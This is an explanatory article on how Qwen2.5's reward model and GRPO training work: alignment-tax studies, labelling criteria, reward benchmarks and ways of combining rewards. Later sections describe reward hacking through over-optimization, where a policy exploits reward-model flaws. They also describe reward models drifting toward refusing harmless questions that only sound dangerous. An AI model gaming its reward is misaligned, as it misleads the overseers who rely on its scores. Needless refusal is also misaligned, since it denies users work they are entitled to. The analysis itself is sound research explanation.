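Crude safety training can greatly reduce a model's reasoning ability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a reasoning model built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and gave it SFT on 1,000 safety examples. With examples that contained a short, fixed passage of reasoning and ended in a refusal, the share of harmful questions that received harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. With examples that contained long reasoning, the share of harmful answers fell only to 30.8%, and accuracy fell only to 56.3%. The researchers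 concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. However, they trained on safety data alone, and the first set of examples also taught the model to stop thinking early, which would hurt its mathematics whatever the examples were about.

The amount of general ability a model loses in DPO depends on the model and the preference pairs. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained two existing assistants on public preference pairs about harmlessness. Training on the full dataset lowered general ability by 1.49 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 5.42 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers then selected 5% of the pairs, favouring those with responses of similar length and those where the model had no strong prior preference. This reduced the losses to 0.13 and 0.93 points.

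Part of this improvement came from training on less data, since models trained on a random 5% lost only 0.70 and 1.08 points. But the selected pairs also improved harmlessness more. On Llama, the share of test pairs where the model gave the less harmful response a higher probability rose by 10.8 points with the selected pairs, compared with 8.7 with the full dataset and 7.0 with the random sample. At least in this experiment, a better result on harmlessness did not require a greater loss of ability.

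An average can also hide a severe loss on one task. Yuan trained the small Qwen3.5 model on preference pairs about financial filings, most of which favoured long, detailed answers. Accuracy fell by only 0.55 points at extracting facts from filings and by 3.52 points at writing commands for a search tool. On a task that required a single label from a fixed list, it fell by 30.16 points, from 93.75% to 63.59%. The preference data contained no examples of the labelling task, but it contained none of fact extraction either. Yuan's experiment used one small model and artificial pairs, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of any loss in Qwen2 or Qwen2.5.

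Training on fixed preference pairs may also make answers less varied. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled repeated answers to questions from TruthfulQA and grouped them by overlap in wording. The Qwen3-14B assistant's answers all fell into one group for 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for the pre-trained model. Disagreement between repeated answers is a common sign that a model is guessing, so less variety can make guesses harder to detect. Liu traced a smaller effect in another model family to DPO, which raised the share of questions with only one group from 1.5% after SFT to 4.0%. But a third family, also trained with DPO, reached only 0.5%, and Alibaba trained Qwen3-14B by distillation, so the Qwen3 result can't be attributed to DPO.

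Researchers disagree about whether the alignment tax can be eliminated. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as an inevitable loss and reports that existing remedies still leave a slight one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, report safer models with fewer over-refusals and no loss of general reasoning, at sizes from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. They trained on safety and reasoning together, and whenever a safety update would have made reasoning worse, they removed the conflicting part. One of the researchers works at Alibaba, but the method came too late for Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. Alibaba has published no comparison with an ordinary optimizer for those generations, so we don't know how large their alignment tax would have been without merging or how much of it merging prevented.

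## The six criteria behind the Qwen2.5 reward model

Qwen2.5's offline pairs covered tasks with checkable answers. For other qualities, the team used a reward model and labelled its training data according to six written criteria. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* defines each criterion in two or three sentences, which leaves many decisions to the labeller. The example prompts below are hypothetical.

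### The criteria one by one

Truthfulness requires responses to be factually accurate and to reflect the context and instructions that the user supplied. These requirements conflict when a user asks for a summary of an article that contains a mistake, because correcting the mistake makes the summary less faithful to the article. Labellers also have to decide how serious an error must be to outweigh a response's strengths. Suppose a user asks, "Who won my school's chess tournament in 1954? Just give me the name." The truthful answer is that the model doesn't know. An invented name follows the instruction and looks more helpful, and a labeller who can't check it may well prefer it.

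Helpfulness is the broadest criterion. It includes following instructions precisely, a skill the offline stage also trained using checking programs. It also includes tone, since the content should be "positive, engaging, educational, and relevant". The definition doesn't settle whether labellers should go by the user's literal request or its apparent purpose. If someone asks why the sky is blue, a one-sentence explanation of how air scatters sunlight is more concise, but four paragraphs on scattering, sunsets and the sky on Mars are more educational.

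Under the conciseness criterion, responses should be succinct and free of excessive detail. Alibaba sets no length, so labellers judge what counts as excessive. Conciseness can conflict with truthfulness when a short answer leaves out an important qualification. For example, answering "yes" to "Did Edison invent the light bulb?" leaves out that other inventors had made electric lamps before Edison's team produced a practical one.

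Under the relevance criterion, every part of a response should relate directly to the user's question, the earlier conversation and the assistant's context. The labeller decides how direct the connection must be. For example, a user might ask, "How can I get charcoal to light faster? I'm grilling in the garage because it's raining." A warning about carbon monoxide doesn't help to light the charcoal, so a labeller with a narrow idea of relevance might mark it down. But the harmlessness criterion requires the warning, because burning charcoal in a garage can kill people.

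Harmlessness has the strictest wording. The model "must prioritize" the safety of users and always encourage ethical conduct, and its responses may contain nothing that "could lead to" crime, immorality or harm. No other definition includes the word "prioritize", so a labeller could reasonably let harmlessness decide every conflict between criteria. We don't know whether Alibaba's labellers did. Taken literally, "could lead to" also covers chemistry homework and crime novels, so labellers have to decide how likely and how serious the harm must be. If a user claims to be locked out and asks how to pick a simple lock, the same instructions would help a homeowner or a burglar. None of the six definitions mentions over-refusal, so helpfulness is the main criterion that discourages it.

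For debiasing, Alibaba names gender, race, nationality and politics but leaves the list open. The model should treat all topics equally and fairly and follow "widely accepted moral and ethical standards". That is clear enough for racist insults, but standards on abortion, the death penalty and disputed borders vary by country, and Alibaba doesn't specify where a standard has to be widely accepted. Labellers must also decide whether fairness means giving two sides equal space or holding them to the same standard of evidence. Debiasing can conflict with truthfulness when groups differ. If a user asks whether men or women commit more murders, the accurate answer is men, by a wide margin, but a labeller who values equal treatment might prefer a vaguer answer.

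The criteria overlap. Relevance is a criterion of its own and also part of helpfulness, and both truthfulness and helpfulness involve following instructions. If labellers counted how many criteria each response satisfied, relevance and instruction following would get extra weight. Separate ratings can also overlap in practice. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Qwen team and Fudan University, found strong correlations among the helpfulness, correctness and coherence ratings in HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which trained annotators rated responses on five dimensions.

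### From six criteria to one score

The team took prompts from public datasets and from a private set of more complex ones. Qwen models at various stages of training generated the responses, some after SFT and others after DPO or reinforcement learning. The team also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Higher temperatures produce more varied responses, including more unusual mistakes.

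People and automated systems then labelled pairs of responses, and the team added the pairs from its DPO training. The team has not published the number of pairs, the share labelled automatically, or whether labellers rated each criterion separately before choosing. Even if they did, the finished pair records only which response they preferred.

Alibaba has not published the loss function for this reward model either. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry loss, which Wang, Lin and colleagues used for their own preference models. Developers usually start with a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. For each preference pair, the loss is:

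$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s(x, y_w) - s(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $s(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The other symbols mean the same as in the DPO loss. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first of two responses is $\sigma$ applied to the first score minus the second.

Suppose the reward model scores the two-sentence answer about bleach at 2.1 and the five-paragraph essay at 0.4. The difference of 1.7 corresponds to an 85% chance that a labeller prefers the short answer. The loss is 0.17 if the labeller did prefer it and 1.87 if the labeller preferred the essay, in which case training moves the two scores closer together.

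The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 100 to both scores wouldn't change the loss, so a score of 2.1 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. It doesn't show that the response is true or safe.

### How the labels set the weights

The loss contains no weight for any of the six criteria, so each criterion's weight depends on the labels. For example, a hypothetical and much simplified reward model could score a response by adding up points for correctness, safety and writing quality. If labellers choose one kind of response over another with probability $p$, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the first kind's score minus the second's is $\log(p/(1-p))$.

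| Pair | Labellers choose the first response | Points this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Well written or plain, otherwise alike | 73% | Good writing: 1.0 |
| Correct but plain, or wrong but well written | 80% | Correctness: 2.4 |
| Safe but plain, or harmful but well written | 87% | Safety: 2.9 |

With these points, a safe but wrong response (2.9) beats a harmful but correct one (2.4) if both are plain. If the developers then double the number of pairs in the second row by adding pairs labelled with an answer key, the correct response wins every added comparison. It now wins 90% of the comparisons in that row, and correctness rises to 3.2 points. The harmful but correct response now beats the safe but wrong one, although the labels about harm haven't changed.

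Qwen2.5's offline pairs could have had this kind of effect, because the team labelled them by correctness and added them to the reward model's data. The effect was probably weaker than in the example. A real reward model is a large network that also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to score answers to algebra questions by correctness and to give safety more weight when a question is about poisons. We also don't know what share of the data the roughly 150,000 offline pairs made up.

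In experiments with real data, the choice of pairs changed the balance considerably. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each of three public preference datasets. They used about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, labelled by helpfulness alone, and about 800,000 from RLHFlow, the largest of the three. The reward model trained on RLHFlow picked the correct solution to mathematics problems 79.4% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the one trained on HelpSteer2. But it scored 60.5% on a test of harmlessness, while the HelpSteer2 model scored 69.4%. Both scored about 92% on a second safety test, so the size of the loss depends on how researchers measure harm.

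*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in reward models trained on two other datasets. One dataset helped more with safety and the other with factuality, and combining them gave the best average. The starting language model also mattered. In mathematics, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant outperformed some built on Llama models ten times as large.

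A criterion also loses weight when labellers disagree about it. If they choose the fairer of two responses 90% of the time, the implied difference in reward is 2.2 points, but if they choose it 63% of the time, the difference is only 0.5. Developers could care a great deal about fairness and still get a reward model that gives it little weight because their labellers had different ideas of what is fair.

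Disagreement of this size is common. For its labelling standards, the Qwen team cites *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a study of how unreliable labels affect reward models. According to the study, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of pairs, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another on about 73%. These figures are for preferences in general, so agreement on bias alone could be higher or lower.

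Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on a public Anthropic dataset and averaged their scores. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average favoured the response that the labeller had rejected. When the researchers trained a new model on only the most doubtful pairs, it did worse than guessing, and reversing the labels improved it. In one of the clearest preferences, a refusal to give a singer's home address scored 9.16 points higher than a response that supplied one. The scores of two almost identical replies to a request for a running plan differed by only 0.003. Harmlessness can therefore have a very large effect on scores in blatant cases. The Qwen team has not published how often its own labellers agreed or whether it corrected doubtful labels.

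Finally, a reward model can learn only from differences it can detect, and length is often easier to detect than whether a historical claim is true. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained reward models on votes from an internet forum, where readers tended to prefer longer answers. Early in training, a model identified the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. Its choices followed length more closely than the readers' votes did. This bias works against conciseness, though more data and larger models reduced it.

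### How the reward model did on tests

The team compared its reward model, Qwen2.5-RM-72B, with two from Nvidia (Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward) and one from Nexusflow (Athene-RM-70B). It used four benchmarks, each of which measures how often a reward model gives the highest score to the response that the benchmark's makers consider best.

- RewardBench consists of pairs in four areas: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The difficult chat pairs include responses that look good but have subtle flaws.
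- RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness in more than 49 real-world scenarios, as its developers explain in *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 did most of the labelling, and people checked it. The benchmark has a pairwise test and a best-of-N test, in which the reward model has to pick the best of several responses.
- PPE has two parts. One uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from different models. The other pairs correct and incorrect responses to questions about knowledge, science, mathematics, code and instruction following.
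- Human-Preference-Chinese is Alibaba's internal set of human preferences in Chinese. Alibaba has not published its contents or size.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Guessing would score 50% on pairs and less on best-of-N.

| Test | Nemotron-4-340B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | Athene-RM-70B | Qwen2.5-RM-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: Chat | 95.80 | 97.50 | 98.32 | 97.21 |
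| RewardBench: Chat Hard | 87.10 | 85.70 | 70.61 | 78.73 |
| RewardBench: Safety | 91.50 | 95.10 | 92.10 | 92.71 |
| RewardBench: Reasoning | 93.60 | 98.10 | 92.19 | 97.65 |
| RMB: Helpfulness, best-of-N | 48.85 | 61.02 | 67.24 | 65.72 |
| RMB: Overall | 59.83 | 64.57 | 73.98 | 68.71 |
| PPE: Chatbot Arena votes | 59.28 | 64.32 | 66.48 | 64.80 |
| PPE: Average of the objective tests | 60.64 | 63.62 | 69.09 | 69.85 |
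| Human-Preference-Chinese | 50.46 | 59.95 | 61.11 | 61.27 |

Qwen2.5-RM-72B is a strong reward model but not clearly the best. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* credits it with first place on PPE, which is true of the objective average, but Athene did better on the human votes. On the Chinese set, Qwen2.5-RM-72B scores 61.27%, only 0.16 points above Athene and not far above guessing. People often disagree about which response in a pair is better, however, so even a perfect reward model could not score 100%.

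The reward model's results on harm vary widely. It made the right choice in 92.71% of RewardBench's safety pairs. On RMB's harmlessness tests, it scored 73.94% on pairs and 56.35% on best-of-N. It beat both Nvidia models on each of these RMB tests. They scored 50.92% and 52.00% on best-of-N. Athene probably did much better. RMB's overall score averages four results, and if Athene had only matched Qwen's reward model on harmlessness, it would have needed more than 98% on pairwise helpfulness to reach its overall score.

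Qwen's reward model did better on helpfulness than on harmlessness in both RMB formats, by 9.4 points on best-of-N and 4.9 on pairs. Nemotron-4-340B did slightly better on harmlessness in both formats, so although harder harmlessness questions might explain Qwen's gap, they can't be harder for every model. The gap may reflect Alibaba's preference data. It doesn't measure how much weight harmlessness has, because a quality can count heavily in a reward model's scores even if the model detects it poorly.

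The truthfulness results mostly measure whether the reward model can recognise a correct answer. It did so for 81.48% of PPE's mathematics pairs, 75.66% of its general knowledge pairs and 59.80% of its graduate-level science pairs. On the instruction-following pairs it scored 67.97%, the best of the four models. Its 64.34% on code is harder to interpret. Wang, Lin and colleagues later found that the correct answer was usually the shorter one in the code pairs written by one of the four models that supplied them, so a reward model's preference for long or short answers can distort its score.

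None of the four benchmarks specifically tests debiasing, one of Alibaba's three value-laden criteria. Some safety questions or human votes may involve prejudice, but Alibaba reports no separate result for it. Alibaba has therefore published its debiasing instruction to labellers but no evidence that the reward model learned it. Conciseness has no test of its own either.

### Whether these scores predict the trained model

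The Qwen team warns against relying on such benchmarks because optimising too much for one can make a reward model worse on others. It also found in repeated experiments that a higher-scoring reward model did not necessarily produce a better policy. The team gives no figures for this finding, but later studies can be used to check it.

The evidence depends on how developers use the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one, without changing the policy. Zhou and colleagues report a positive correlation between RMB scores and performance on alignment tasks. Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2, their harder successor to RewardBench, in which the reward model usually has to pick the one acceptable response out of four. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question from seven existing benchmarks. A reward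 model's RewardBench 2 score correlated strongly with the quality of the answers it chose (0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship).

Reinforcement learning gave a much weaker result. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 different reward models, using PPO, an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO. Reward models with very low scores produced worse policies, but suitable ones with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy because the researchers had built them from a different starting model.

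The difference between the starting models could be small. The policy was a Tulu 3 model and the unsuitable reward models came from Meta's Llama 3.1 assistant, but both come from the same pre-trained Llama model and differ only in post-training. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different kinds of prompts. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well and reinforcement learning results poorly.

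These findings support Alibaba's warning as it applies to reinforcement learning, which is what Alibaba used Qwen2.5-RM-72B for. They also suggest that Alibaba's training set-up was better than the benchmark scores alone indicate, because the reward model learned from responses by Qwen models and the team used the same prompts for the reward model and for reinforcement learning. Someone who used this reward model to train a Llama policy might get worse results than Alibaba did.

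Neither experiment by Malik and colleagues shows whether a reward model that scores well on safety produces a safer policy, which is the link that matters most for harmlessness and debiasing. This link has the least evidence because the seven benchmarks in the best-of-N experiment cover mathematics, code, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and general answer quality, and none tests for harm or bias.

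RewardBench 2 supports Alibaba's decision to train instruction following offline. The benchmark's top 21 reward models scored between 88% and 97% on safety but only between 35% and 66% on following precise instructions. Reward models seem to be better at judging whether a response should comply with a dubious request than at checking it against a precise constraint, such as not using a certain letter.

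### What more preference data would improve

In WorldPM, Wang, Lin and colleagues on the Qwen team tried to improve reward models by training them on far more data. They collected about 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. In each pair, they treated the response with the higher score as better, calculating scores from upvotes, downvotes and whether the asker had accepted the response. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs and measured the loss on other preference tests.

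With more data, models of every size became steadily better at spotting factual errors and well-written answers to the wrong question. On questions with known answers, such as mathematics and science, only the largest model improved on every test. No model improved steadily at matching the subjective preferences of Chatbot Arena voters, trained annotators and GPT-4. The researchers think the forum's preferences conflict with these, partly over length, since larger models with more training gave less credit for long answers.

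While the reward models got better at recognising truth, they became worse later in training at judging harmless questions that only sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game, and more inclined to favour refusals. They remained good at recognising harmful content. On RMB's harmlessness test, the largest model's loss rose. Stack Exchange is mostly about programming, mathematics and other technical subjects, so training on it may do little to help a model judge harm.

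The researchers then used the large model as a starting point for ordinary reward models. This improved most helpfulness and correctness scores, but at 72 billion parameters the safety results were mixed. With the RLHFlow data, for example, the RMB harmlessness score fell from 60.5% to 60.0%.

They also ran a test that bears more directly on Alibaba's warning. They trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the same internal preference data, one of them starting from WorldPM, and used each to train QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, with GRPO. The policy trained with the WorldPM version scored higher on all eight benchmarks. On Alibaba's internal tests, it gained 7.9 points in code, 5.0 in instruction following, 4.6 in creative writing, 2.3 in mathematics and 1.1 in answering open questions. A better reward model can therefore produce a better policy, at least when both reward models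 are from the same family and learn from the same labels. The researchers did not publish benchmark scores for these two reward models, so the experiment doesn't show whether those scores would have predicted the gains.

The Qwen team's internal tests follow the method of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which a language model compares two answers to a difficult prompt. In Arena-Hard, the judge is instructed to correct mistakes and then consider whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise. These instructions cover four of the six labelling criteria, if correcting mistakes counts as truthfulness, but omit harmlessness and debiasing. A reward model could therefore become worse at both without lowering the scores by which the team measured success here.

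## How reward scores change the model in Qwen2.5

In the last stage of Qwen2.5's post-training, GRPO uses the reward model's scores to update the policy's weights. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang et al., 2024) introduced GRPO as an alternative to PPO that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains an extra network, about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares each response's score with the average score of the policy's responses to the same prompt.

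### From scores to updates

Each response gets an advantage, which measures how far its score lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$ (not the probability ratio in the DPO loss), $G$ is the number of responses, and std is the standard deviation. Suppose the policy answers the bleach question eight times, and the reward model gives four answers a 6 and the other four a 4. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1.07, so the advantages are +0.94 and −0.94. (All examples here use the sample standard deviation.)

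Adding 100 to every score or multiplying every score by 10 would not change the advantages. This suits a reward model trained on preference pairs, because its scores are only relative.

Training then changes the weights to increase this objective:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta K_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

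- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and groups of responses, and $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $y_i$.
- $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current policy gives token $t$, divided by the probability under the policy that wrote the response.
- The clip function keeps that ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, making a token in a good response more than 20% likelier brings no further gain.
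- $K_{i,t}$ estimates how far the policy has moved from a reference model. It equals $q - \log q - 1$, where $q$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. It is 0 when the two agree and 0.19 when the policy gives the token twice the probability.
- $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty.

Every token in a response has the same advantage, so if an answer scores well because it warns about chlorine gas, training also reinforces its greeting and punctuation.

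According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, the policy writes eight responses to each query. Each episode (one round of generating and scoring responses) uses 2,048 samples. A sample is one query with one response, so an episode covers 256 queries. The batch for each update is also 2,048 samples. If the team uses each batch only once, the policy hasn't changed since it wrote the responses, so every ratio is 1 and the clipping has no effect. The team has not published $\beta$, $\varepsilon$ or the number of episodes.

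The team trains the model on the same queries it used to train the reward model, starting with those whose responses receive the most varied scores. It says this order makes learning more effective. We don't know whether training reached the queries whose responses receive nearly equal scores.

### When harmlessness counts and when it cancels out

Suppose, as an illustration, that the reward were $a \cdot \text{helpfulness} + b \cdot \text{harmlessness}$, where $a$ is 1 and harmlessness is 1 for a harmless response and 0 for a harmful one. Qwen2.5's reward model actually gives a single score, which may not split this way.

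All eight answers to the bleach question are harmless. Four have a helpfulness score of 6 and four have a score of 4. The rewards are 8 and 6 if $b$ is 2, and 56 and 54 if $b$ is 50. The advantages are +0.94 and −0.94 in both cases, because the harmlessness term raises every reward and the average by the same amount.

Suppose a user asks how to make chlorine gas to use against a neighbour. Four responses comply and score 6 each for helpfulness. Two refuse but suggest ways to settle the dispute, and score 3 each. Two refuse curtly and score 1 each. The table shows the advantages for three values of $b$.

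| $b$ | Complies | Refuses and suggests alternatives | Refuses curtly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.76 | 0 | −1.53 |
| 6 | −0.76 | +1.53 | 0 |
| 50 | −0.93 | +0.98 | +0.89 |

At $b = 2$, training makes the policy more willing to help with the attack. At $b = 6$, it favours the refusals that suggest alternatives. At $b = 50$, it reinforces curt refusals almost as strongly as those that suggest alternatives, because the difference in harmlessness far outweighs the difference in helpfulness.

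If SFT has already taught the model to refuse this request, all eight responses are harmless and $b$ cancels out again. If four of them are curt and four suggest alternatives, the ones that suggest alternatives get an advantage of +0.94 and the curt ones get −0.94, whatever $b$ is. The update therefore only teaches the model to suggest alternatives when it refuses the poison gas request.

So a criterion's effective weight depends on the reward model, the mix of queries, and what the model learned in earlier stages. A developer could give harmlessness a very large weight and it might change almost nothing during online training, but it would still act as a safeguard. If seven of eight responses were equally scored refusals and the other complied, the compliant response would get an advantage of −2.47 for any $b$ large enough to make it score lowest.

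Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result in *MO-GRPO*. If a reward is the sum of several uncorrelated parts, each part's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total. For example, two parts with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98. The part that varies more dominates the advantage, even if the developer considers both equally important.

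The researchers saw the effect when they trained models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant's readability score from 0.66 to 0.74 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.67 to 0.65. It raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. One of the Llama model's outputs scored 0.99 for readability despite containing no Japanese. When the researchers normalised each reward separately before adding them, a judge model preferred Qwen's translations to the original model's in 88.8% of comparisons, up from 53.0% with ordinary GRPO.

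### How small differences in style become large

Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges tiny differences. Suppose all eight answers about bleach are correct, safe and two sentences long. Seven score 5.00 and one scores 5.01, perhaps because it has a friendlier opening. That answer gets an advantage of +2.47 and the others get −0.35. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that the size of the gap makes no difference in such a group, so the answer would get the same advantage if it scored 10.

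The extra 0.01 may also be noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each learned score as true quality plus noise. It reports better results without the division when rewards were noisy, but little difference when they were noise-free and rare. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, the minimum error of an update on a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards.

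The Qwen2.5 report doesn't give the advantage formula. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), on the team's specialised mathematics models, gives a formula that includes the division, so the general models probably used it too. Training on high-variance queries first would reduce the problem, because real differences in quality are more likely to outweigh the noise there. But if training went on to queries with eight almost equally good answers, differences due to style or chance would have changed the model as much as real differences in quality.

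### A published rule that puts correctness first

For the mathematics models, Alibaba did publish how it combined two rewards:

$$r = \sigma(\alpha \cdot r_m) + (r_v - 1)$$

$r_m$ is the reward model's score, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and $r_v$ is 1 if a verifier judges the final answer correct and 0 if it doesn't. Since $\sigma$ gives a number between 0 and 1, a correct response has a total between 0 and 1, and a wrong one has a total between −1 and 0. The reward model can therefore change the order among correct responses and among wrong ones, but it can't rank a wrong response above a correct one. The scores in this table are invented.

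| Response | $r_m$ | $\sigma(0.5\,r_m)$ | $r_v - 1$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing reasoning | 2 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Correct, unconvincing reasoning | −4 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Wrong, convincing reasoning | 6 | 0.95 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Wrong, unconvincing reasoning | −2 | 0.27 | −1 | −0.73 |

The rule always ranks correct responses above wrong ones, but training can still encourage a wrong response. In a group of two correct but unconvincing responses, one convincing wrong response and five unconvincing wrong ones, the average reward is −0.43. The convincing wrong response scores above that average, so GRPO makes it more likely. Its advantage is +0.93, compared with +1.33 for the correct responses and −0.72 for the other wrong ones.

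The team reduced this risk by filtering its queries. It had SFT models answer each problem eight times and kept only the roughly 66,000 problems with two to five correct answers. With 32 responses per problem during training, nearly every group should then contain both correct and wrong ones. The verifier's scores therefore rarely cancel out the way harmlessness scores do when every response is safe.

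Alibaba has published no comparable rule for harmlessness or debiasing in Qwen2.5. The general reward model weighs both against style in a single score, and the published method does not guarantee that a harmless response scores higher than a well-written harmful one.

### Combining helpfulness and safety

Developers with separate rewards can set such priorities directly, but a larger weight isn't always enough. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that when one goal is much easier than another, a model often concentrates on the easier one whatever the weights are. Counting the easier reward only if the response scored well enough on the harder one worked better. In the chlorine example, helpfulness would count only for harmless responses. Responses that comply would then score 0, and every refusal would beat them, even with $b$ at 0. The researchers tested the idea on accuracy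 and length, but not on harm.

Adding rewards before normalising them loses information. Suppose a policy writes two responses, and two verifiers each give a response 0 or 1. If one response passes both checks and the other fails both, their advantages are +0.71 and −0.71. The advantages are the same if the first response passes only one check and the second still fails both. If each reward is normalised separately and the results are then added, the first response gets +1.41 for passing both checks and +0.71 for passing one.

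In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant on instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, with four responses per prompt and a separate reward model for each goal. They added the rewards, multiplied them or normalised them separately. They also tested their own method, PRISM, which learns a variant of the policy for each reward and another for bad responses, then combines the variants' predictions for each token. The table gives helpfulness and harmlessness scores on three sets of prompts.

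| Method | Alpaca | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 3.03 / 3.49 | 3.03 / 4.03 | 4.79 / 6.34 |
| Multiplied | 3.02 / 3.48 | 3.02 / 4.03 | 4.79 / 6.34 |
| Normalised separately | 2.95 / 3.44 | 3.03 / 4.02 | 4.79 / 6.33 |
| PRISM | 3.17 / 3.65 | 3.14 / 4.15 | 4.86 / 6.36 |

The first three methods gave almost identical results. But on a tool-use task with the same starting model, replacing added rewards with separate normalisation raised the share of responses that followed the required format from 64.4% to 93.8%, and strict accuracy from 27.8% to 36.4%.

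One possible explanation is that Alpaca consists mostly of ordinary requests. If nearly all responses to them are harmless, their harmlessness rewards will differ little, and the method of combining those rewards with helpfulness will hardly matter. Liang and colleagues did not report how often the responses differed in harmlessness, so this is a guess. PRISM's gains on both scores suggest that the two goals need not conflict, at least on these prompts. But the table has no scores for the model before this training. The evaluation also uses the same kinds of learned rewards as the training, so a policy that had learned to exploit flaws in those reward models could also score well.

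### Over-optimization

When a policy trains on a learned reward for too long, its reward scores can keep rising while the quality of its responses stagnates or falls. Researchers call this over-optimization, and it is one way reward hacking develops. For example, if training keeps rewarding a confident tone, the policy's answers eventually sound more confident than any in the reward model's training data, and the reward model scores them less reliably.

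In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) trace the problem to this growing mismatch. They show that even unlimited preference data from the SFT model may not lead to the best policy, because the policy's responses no longer resemble the SFT model's. To correct for this, they retrain the reward model on the same pairs, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to produce.

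In the experiments, a stronger reward model judged the outputs instead of humans. Before PPO, 31.6% of the summaries from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model beat the reference summaries. Ordinary PPO raised that share to 80.5%, and using the corrected reward model raised it to 89.6%. The correction helped less on a chatbot task, where the result was 69.5%, compared with 66.1% for ordinary PPO. Part of the gain may come from another change, because the reference model was also updated during training. In a test on a different model, that change alone accounted for much of the improvement.

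Qwen2.5 had some protection because some of its reward model's training data came from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning and probably resembled the later policy. In some experiments, Shao and colleagues kept retraining the reward model as the policy changed, using new responses mixed with 10% older data. Alibaba doesn't report doing this for Qwen2.5.

The penalty for moving away from the reference model also limits over-optimization. Shao and colleagues set its coefficient, $\beta$, to 0.04, while the Qwen2.5-Math team used 0.001, a penalty 40 times weaker. The mathematics models could be allowed to move further because a verifier checked their answers. The Qwen team has not published the value for the general Qwen2.5 models or any comparison of reward scores with human ratings during training, so we can't tell whether the scores and ratings diverged.

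Reward scores that are too close together cause a different problem. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that learning is slow if a reward model gives similar scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. Their lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance to one-eighth doubles the bound.

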